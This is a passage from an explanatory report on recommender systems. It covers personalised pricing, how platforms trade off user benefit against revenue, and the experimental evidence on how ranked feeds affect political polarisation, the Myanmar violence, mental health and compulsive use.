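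### Personalised prices

Personalised pricing uses data about an individual to decide what to charge them. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes with time or demand but is the same for everyone who buys at that moment.

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies that supply pricing technology or advice to explain how their services used personal data. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the data could include a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. The report relied on hypothetical examples, so it shows what the tools could do, but not how often shops use them to raise prices. In one example, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. Even if each thermometer had the same price for everyone, the ranking would make the parent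 likely to pay more.

Whether personalised prices help poorer people depends on why their willingness to pay differs from other people's. In the invented examples below, a seller has 100 richer and 100 poorer customers, and each sale costs the seller $2.

| Product | Most that richer buyers will pay | Most that poorer buyers will pay | Most profitable single price | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
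| Film subscription | $10 | $5 | $10 | $10 for richer buyers, $5 for poorer buyers |
| Groceries at a local shop | $6 | $8 | $6 | $6 for richer buyers, $8 for poorer buyers |

If the film service charges everyone the same price, it makes $800 at $10 and only $600 at $5, so it charges $10, which prices out poorer customers. Personalised prices let those customers subscribe. They gain little if the service charges the most they are willing to pay, but sellers can only estimate that amount, so some people would pay less than their maximum.

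At the local shop, poorer customers are willing to pay more because many have no car and cannot easily go elsewhere. The most profitable single price is $6, which everyone accepts. Personalisation makes the poorer customers pay $2 more for the same groceries and brings in no new customers. In general, poorer buyers are more likely to benefit from personalised pricing if a single price would exclude them, and more likely to lose if they can already afford the product but have few alternatives. Competition can protect them, because a rival can use the same data to offer them a discount, but this helps little if they can reach only one shop.

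Since November 2025, New York has required businesses, with some exceptions, to state that "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when they use personal data to set an individual's price. The notice alerts people that they might find a better price elsewhere, but it does not show what other people pay or whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price.

Personalised pricing can be hard to identify from outside a company. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers using the grocery delivery service Instacart at the same time saw different prices for the same items at the same shops, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said that the prices came from random tests and did not depend on personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. Random and personalised pricing can look the same in a small sample,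 so researchers would need to check whether the same kinds of people repeatedly got higher prices. A company could also use random tests to learn which customers will tolerate a price increase.

### How much weight users get

These conflicts have a common form. A platform can score each possible item, ad or offer as a weighted sum:

score = w_u × benefit to user + w_c × benefit to creator + w_r × platform's revenue

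Suppose a shop can recommend one of two pairs of headphones. The first is worth $10 more to the user than its price, and the second is worth $8 more. Either sale earns the manufacturer $2, while the shop earns $1 from the first pair and $4 from the second. The shop scores each pair by adding these three amounts, giving the user's and manufacturer's gains a weight of 1. If it gives its own revenue a weight of 0.5, the first pair scores 12.5 and the second scores 12. If it raises that weight to 1, the scores are 13 and 14. The second pair scores higher whenever the weight on revenue is above two-thirds.

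Designers can instead limit the influence of revenue, for example by letting it affect the choice only among items that are nearly as good for the user as the best one. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe such methods but warn that they become much harder to compute as the number of limits grows.

Even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to keep users satisfied, because unhappy users leave. Suppose a platform earns $10 a month from each user and keeps 95% of its users each month. It can expect to earn a total of $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200 per user. Now suppose it shows more ads and earns $12 a month from each user. The total falls to about $171 if retention drops to 93%, but rises to about $218 if retention drops only to 94.5%.

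The platform therefore weighs a benefit or harm to users by how much it changes their chance of staying, multiplied by what a user who stays is worth. In this example, an unwanted sponsored item that earns 5 cents but lowers the chance of staying by 0.05 percentage points costs the platform 10 cents in future revenue. If users have no alternative platform, the same item might lower that chance by only 0.01 percentage points and cost 2 cents, which makes it profitable. The platform similarly gives more weight to creators who could move elsewhere than to those who depend on it.

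Competition for advertisers can have the opposite effect, because a platform that turns away doubtful advertisers may lose their money to a less careful rival. A company's planning horizon also matters. Over three months, the platform with extra ads and 93% retention earns about $33.50 per user, compared with $28.50 for the original platform, although it earns less in the long run. Stray and colleagues note that current recommenders handle long-term outcomes poorly.

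A platform's concern for its reputation protects users only from harms they notice and blame on the platform. Someone who loses money to a scam ad may tell friends and close their account. A woman who is never shown a job ad won't know to complain, so the risk of losing users or damaging its reputation gives the platform little reason to show it to her.

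## Effects on political attitudes

People may not notice if a feed changes their political views. To test whether feeds have this effect, researchers have altered the feeds of people using real platforms and then surveyed them about politics. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no clear effect on attitudes. Later experiments, mostly on X, found small effects.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 70 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 40.

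### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, and each ran from 24 September to 23 December. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a design only if it was infeasible or raised legal or privacy problems, and it could not censor the findings.

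*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved some users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Their affective polarisation, opinions on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

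A second experiment tested whether people become polarised because they mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These sources then made up 36.2% of the feed, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The other side's share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources with no clear leaning also filled some of the space. None of the eight main attitudes measured changed detectably. Participants were also more likely than before to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

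The third experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Scimex, a science news site, reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Again, political attitudes did not change detectably, but participants knew less about the news. According to Guess, quoted by Princeton SPIA, this is because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

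### What these experiments could have missed

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) calculates that the experiments would have had trouble detecting effects on affective polarisation smaller than about 0.03 SD. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or 0.0275 SD a year, so each experiment could have missed an effect as large as a typical year's growth. Participants had also spent an average of only about six weeks with their new feeds when they answered the surveys.

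Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. The experiments changed each participant's feed but not those of friends and family, reduced exposure to political content only modestly, and lasted weeks instead of years. An undetected effect of 0.03 SD could therefore correspond to a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, up to about half of the 40-year rise.

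But if the true effect is zero, multiplying it by 20 still gives zero. Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation in the United States had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries had no similar increase. Cable television and talk radio also spread a great deal of partisan material.

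### Meta's emergency measures

During the study, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that these changes altered the ranked feed with which the chronological feed was compared, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

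Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues, using separate data from Meta, found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Suppose the chronological feed contains 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed contains 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, the ranked feed would have contained about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the changes affected only part of the study period and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

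The original paper did acknowledge that the results might have been different with another ranking system, and the random assignment remains sound. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with the ranking that Facebook used during an unusual few months, so it cannot show that Facebook's ordinary ranking limits misinformation. If the emergency changes also made the ranked feed less polarising than usual, the experiment would have understated the benefit of leaving it.

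This problem is probably less serious for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had ranked feeds and so presumably both experienced the changes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta studies tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. This was possible because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants were already using the chronological one. In summer 2023, without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

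The table gives effects in standard deviations. In the four rows on political views, a positive number means a shift towards conservative views or, on Ukraine, towards pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
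| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

All the effects of switching on the ranked feed are statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarisation, which is zero. None of the effects of switching it off are statistically significant. People who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

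The results for switching the algorithm on are fairly imprecise because they depend on the 1,206 participants who started with the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the overall shift in views runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. The result for switching it off comes from about three times as many people. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, views would have moved by about −0.12 SD. The reported figures imply a range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, which rules that out.

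Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Some people who see posts by conservative activists in the ranked feed start following those activists. They still follow them after switching the algorithm off, so their posts stay in the feed.

The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Among participants who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. If those who were moved had viewed the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would also have been 9 percentage points higher than for those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

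The increase in people following conservative accounts explains why an effect might last, but it is a weaker explanation of how the effect arose. If the whole shift of 0.12 SD had come from the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account, they would have had to move by more than 3 SD on average, which is implausible. Much of the shift probably came from what people saw in the ranked feed itself, or from changes among people who already followed such accounts. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

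Differences between the participants could also explain part of the asymmetry. People who started with the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the results, but people who want more control over their feed may react differently to its content.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who left Facebook for a month became less polarised. This would fit their explanation, because leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow there. But Cunningham finds the result weaker than it looks. The index of polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, with the largest part of the change coming from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's view. Leaving Facebook would naturally change their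 answers to that question. The experiment's two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

The conservative direction of the shift reflects the ranked feed's larger share of right-leaning posts in 2023. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. A different algorithm could lead people to follow quite different accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's account suggestions during the 2022 midterm elections. Networks built from those suggestions were less politically uniform than networks built on social endorsement, and the accounts in them were less likely to share false or misleading claims about the election.

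### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change only hostile political posts. This is the experiment that The Decoder described, and *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2025. A political post counted as hostile if the language model found at least four of eight features in it, such as opposition to cooperation between parties.

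The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 X users. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts further down some users' feeds and added hostile posts to others'. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
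|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each result alone is barely statistically significant. Together they are more convincing because they come from separate groups and go in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted. If neither change had any effect, the probability of two significant results in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 1,600.

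The size of the effects is much less certain. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which (10.6%) were hostile before the changes. On those averages, one group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other only about four more. It would be surprising if adding four posts really had as large an effect as removing 15. The added posts were all attacks by the participant's own side, which might have made them more influential, but the effects could also be similar in size by chance.

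The experiment measured lasting effects only on the day after it ended. In questions shown within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported feeling about 5 points angrier. These differences were gone by the final survey, so the change in warmth may fade too. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

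### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings at the same time on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and selected the other three through a competition.

Several of the rankings use bridging, which favours items that people who usually disagree would approve of. The table shows how each ranking changed affective polarisation and users' reported experiences on the platforms. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

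| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064* |
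| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters should value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to the user's interests | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The second ranking used the formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The last two terms cover features such as moral outrage and insults. Suppose a thoughtful but insulting post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.8 for toxicity. Its total is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it ranks below a plainer post that scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the others. The first ranking would put the insulting post above the plainer one.

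These two rankings look for constructive language and don't check whether people on both sides approve of a post. Diverse Approval comes closer, but it relies on a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualifies if both ratings are at least 3.

All five rankings reduced polarisation in the sample, although only two did so significantly, and the experiment was too small to show which was best. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, takes the pattern as a sign that the platforms' own algorithms tend to polarise people, but the evidence for this is weak. The Add News ranking, for example, put new material into the feed, and adding reliable news can reduce polarisation even if the original feed did not increase it.

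The combined reduction would probably occur by chance about 2% of the time if the rankings had no effect. That is reasonable evidence, but polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. The thermometer gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, which was significant only at the more lenient 10% level. People appeared to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Someone who wants people to be fairer to their opponents might welcome only the first change.

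Daily time spent on desktop computers fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief. But one of the rankings, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is true of X but not of Facebook or Reddit.

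The slightly worse user experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these rankings may have pushed out posts people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones is more promising, because it reduced polarisation almost as much as Add News did without clearly worsening the user experience.

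The experiment ran for six months, but the polarisation result is based on a shorter period of exposure to the new rankings. Three of the rankings did not start until October 2024, and on Facebook they started two weeks before the election. The last full survey was in January 2025. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment supports the more modest claim that small effects can appear over a few months while the new ranking is in place.

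### Why the results differ

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length of change | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | Affective polarisation | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | About a third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | Affective polarisation | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | 3 months | Affective polarisation | None detected |
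| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Either switch | 7 weeks | Affective polarisation and partisanship | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, 2024 | More hostile posts | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.5 degrees colder |
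| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to about 4 months before the last survey | Affective polarisation | 0.027 SD lower |

Limited statistical power explains much of the apparent conflict between the first three rows and the last. An effect of 0.027 SD is about the smallest the Meta experiments could detect, so they could easily have missed one of that size. The null result from the experiment on like-minded sources is harder to explain by limited power, because that experiment was the most sensitive, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD within its own sample.

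The experiments also differed in the content they changed. Reducing like-minded sources on Facebook removed only 1.24 uncivil posts from a typical user's day, compared with about 15 hostile posts in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, roughly 12 times as many, although the definitions differ. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of two experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, concludes that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The other, Daniel Gayo Avello, sees the Piccardi experiment as a direct challenge to the Meta research, which seems too strong because a chronological feed may leave attitudes unchanged even if a feed with fewer hostile posts improves them.

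Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Views on a current war or a criminal investigation are probably easier to change than feelings about a party someone has supported for decades. In the 2023 experiment on X, participants changed their views on current events like these but not their feelings about parties. The Bluesky experiment likewise found that a feed could change how much hostility people perceived between political groups. But the choice of outcome doesn't explain all the differences between studies, since the study of like-minded sources also measured opinions on issues and candidates and found no clear change.

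The difference between adding and removing an algorithm explains the 2023 results on X well, but it doesn't explain why people who already had ranked feeds responded to the changes made in 2024. A more targeted change seems to have affected them even though they kept following the same accounts.

The effects of platform and period are harder to separate from those of other differences between the studies. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020, but 32% of what participants saw in the 2024 experiment on hostile posts, which excluded people with few political posts. Changing political posts should have a larger effect on people who see many of them. The Meta studies also took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when many people had already made up their minds. To test these explanations properly, researchers would need to make the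 same change on several platforms, both during and outside an election.

### How much a small shift matters

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree reduction with the long-term rise in American polarisation, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year. On that basis, the rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth. The reduction in the full index, 0.027 SD, equals only about one year's growth on Cunningham's figures, though this comparison is inexact because those figures use the spread of opinion in 1978. Neither comparison shows that ranking caused the earlier growth.

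Small average changes can affect many people on a large platform. Suppose polarisation scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and everyone's score falls by 0.027 SD. About 1% of people would move from above the old average to below it. On a platform with 100 million users, that is a million people, though none of them would have changed much. Fewer people would cross a threshold at the extremes, but those changes may matter more. In every million people, about 22,750 start more than 2 SD above the average, and the shift would reduce that number by about 1,400.

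The calculation assumes that the most hostile people move as much as everyone else, which these experiments do not establish. Stray and colleagues also found no significant effect on support for partisan violence. A shift in opinions may not produce an equal shift in votes. On X in 2023, politically important views changed, but people's party loyalties stayed the same.

A platform-wide change could have a larger effect than the experiments suggest. The experiments used browser extensions that did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They also did not capture how users affect one another or how a new ranking would change the incentives of politicians and journalists. However, creators might learn to make divisive posts that the new ranking scores as constructive, which would weaken the effect. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these factors.

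### Violence against communities

The most serious accusations concern violence, and the main case is Myanmar. In August 2017, the country's military began a campaign of killings, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Hostility towards the Rohingya was much older than Facebook, but by then many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook.

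Strong evidence shows that people used Facebook to spread hatred in Myanmar and that the company did too little about it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that its response had been slow and ineffective. That August, Reuters reported finding more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still on Facebook. *The New York Times* later reported that military personnel had secretly run pages that seemed to be about news or celebrities and used them to spread propaganda. In November 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

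The evidence about ranking is weaker. Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* argues that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya and so contributed to the violence. It draws on internal documents in which staff said that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement helped hate speech flourish. One document, from 2020, concerns a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim preaching. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else.

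That figure shows that recommendations could spread such material in Myanmar, but it dates from three years after the expulsions. Researchers outside Meta have no comparable data for 2017, so they cannot say how many people saw hateful posts because of ranking. A chronological feed would still have shown the military's posts to everyone who followed its disguised pages.

It is also hard to tell how far the posts led to violence. Soldiers carried out much of it under orders that commanders could have given without a recommender system. Online hatred may have had more influence on civilians who joined in, or on a public that tolerated the campaign. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence.

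Research in Germany provides better evidence of a link between social media and attacks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in places where people used Facebook heavily. The link weakened during internet or Facebook outages. This suggests that access to the platform contributed to the violence, but the outages cut off messages, groups and chronological posts as well as ranked ones.

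Facebook's failure to remove incitement in Myanmar was serious whether or not its algorithm spread the posts further, but the best way to prevent such harm depends on how much the ranking contributed. If it did little, more moderators who could read Burmese would have helped more than a different feed. If it greatly extended the posts' reach, Facebook could have limited some of the harm by changing the ranking, even before anyone had reviewed each post.

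## Effects on time use and mental health

Most research on mental health compares people who have a social media account with people who don't. Like the German research on internet outages, it therefore doesn't isolate the effect of personalised ranking from the effects of friends' photos, messages and late nights. Nor does it show whether design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling are harmful in themselves. For example, finding that people feel better without Instagram doesn't establish whether they would feel equally good using it without autoplay.

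### Giving up an account

The largest experiment on giving up social media took place before the 2020 US election, in the same collaboration with Meta as the feed experiments. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for the first week only. Participants later reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks.

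The extra five weeks away improved emotional state by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users, though the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect. Unplanned analyses suggest that the effect of leaving Facebook was largest for people over 35, and that of leaving Instagram was largest for women under 25.

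Phone records show that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps. If people moved to TikTok and it made them as anxious as Instagram had, the experiment would show no effect even though both apps were harmful.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

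In a deactivation experiment, one person leaves while their friends stay. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, instead studied what happened when Facebook reached whole communities. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. The researchers matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey.

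One study compared changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that had not. Suppose the share of students with poor mental health rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 24% to 25% at one still without it. The method attributes the extra 2 percentage points to Facebook, on the assumption that both colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend.

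Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise in the share with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and missed social events there. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that the harm probably came from social comparison, and they found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use caused it.

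This is some of the best evidence that social media can harm young adults, but personalised ranking cannot explain the harm, because Facebook had no news feed at the time. Switching off ranking today would not necessarily remove this kind of harm.

### Self-control and habit

Many people say they use social media more than they want to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested this with 1,933 American adults. An app measured how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers looked for the two components of addiction as economists define it: habit formation, where using something now increases later use, and self-control problems, where people use something more than they had planned.

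One experiment tested whether app use is habitual by paying some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, about a fifth of the original reduction.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily limits that blocked an app once time ran out. The limits were optional, but 89% of these participants used them, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests self-control problems because people who always stuck to their plans would have no reason to pay for it.

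Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also underestimated their own future use. These findings cast doubt on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumptions that users correctly predict how much a visit will benefit them and that past use does not strengthen craving.

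Overuse is distinct from poor mental health. Paying people to reduce their use improved their overall well-being by 0.09 SD, but most of the gain came from better concentration, and the effects on happiness, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The participants were 34 years old on average. The researchers also guided them through setting limits, so an optional setting that users have to find in a menu would probably achieve less.

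### Why use does not prove benefit

A platform can make people worse off even if they have perfect self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students had a reason to be honest because the researchers might act on their answers.

| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
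|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave while everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if other participating students had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

The $55 compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it. The usual argument from revealed preference, that people who use a product and want money to give it up must benefit from it, therefore doesn't hold here. Suppose a student with the average valuations places a value of zero on a campus without TikTok. Using TikTok on a campus that has it is then worth −$24, and being left out is worth $55 less, or −$79. The student sensibly opens the app every day because −$24 is better than −$79, although they would prefer it not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

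Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that even among participants who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay something to have it deactivated across their campus. Users who wanted their platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Students valued map apps positively even when everyone would lose them, so the results do not simply reflect a dislike of technology or a confusing questionnaire.

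The trap seems real for many students, but the exact amounts are less reliable. Only 57% of students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, chose to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers had promised a campus-wide deactivation only if two-thirds of students joined, and students in the Instagram study thought this had about a 45% chance of happening. The results also vary with the question. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for a collective deactivation, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for a collective deactivation and 57% would rather live in a world without Instagram.

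Closing one platform might also move the trap to others. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they were the only ones to leave.

### Autoplay, endless scrolling and personalised feeds

Few experiments isolate individual design features. In *Can't Stop* (2026), 104 people tried three ways of interrupting endless scrolling on short-video apps over seven days. A pop-up message stopped people fastest, especially those with low self-control, but quickly lost its influence if ignored. Visual effects that gradually intensified took longer to work, but participants continued to consider them effective. The study did not test a feed that ends, and its results concern scrolling, not mental health.

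People can also spend the time they save in one app on another. *SwitchTube* (2026) compared three interfaces for watching YouTube videos in a separate app, but did not measure how long participants spent on YouTube itself.

Researchers have tested personalised ranking more directly by asking people to turn it off. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week, they used TikTok less often and for less time, felt more in control, and enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could have come from knowing they were in a study or from other differences between the weeks.

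Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) ran a two-week field experiment with 612 TikTok users in the European Union, where large platforms must offer a feed without personalisation. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarisation.

An experiment on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, tested the effects of both personalisation and the app as a whole. One group logged out to disable the personalisation algorithm, and another stopped using Douyin completely (Gao, 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*). According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), the group without personalisation used Douyin less after the four-week experiment ended and reported working or studying more efficiently. The group that gave up Douyin returned to its previous level of use and, unexpectedly, reported worse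 mental health.

These results, along with the 2020 Meta experiments in which people spent less time on chronological feeds, are good evidence that personalised ranking increases use. They do not show that it worsens the average user's mental health, at least over a few weeks. The extra use is not necessarily unwanted either, because people would also spend less time on a duller feed. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance to be without it, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Researchers could apply this to ranking by asking people what they would pay to have tomorrow's feed without personalisation.

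### When distressing content brings more of it

A feed that does little harm on average could still harm a vulnerable minority. In a hypothetical example, sad videos initially make up 5% of the feed of a teenager who is going through a bad time. The teenager watches 60% of them to the end, compared with 30% of other videos. Each day, the service sets the share of sad videos in the feed to match their share of the videos the teenager finished the day before. The share rises to 9.5% after one day, 17% after two, 30% after three and 46% after four.

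In this invented example, only the system's record of the teenager has changed, so the loop is a feature loop. If the videos also deepen the teenager's distress and make the teenager linger longer, an individual loop speeds up the process. The system treats lingering as interest, although people also linger on things that upset them.

The case of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14, made the danger widely known in Britain. At the 2022 inquest, the coroner found that algorithms had shown her harmful material in concentrated periods, including some she had not requested, and that online content had contributed to her death.

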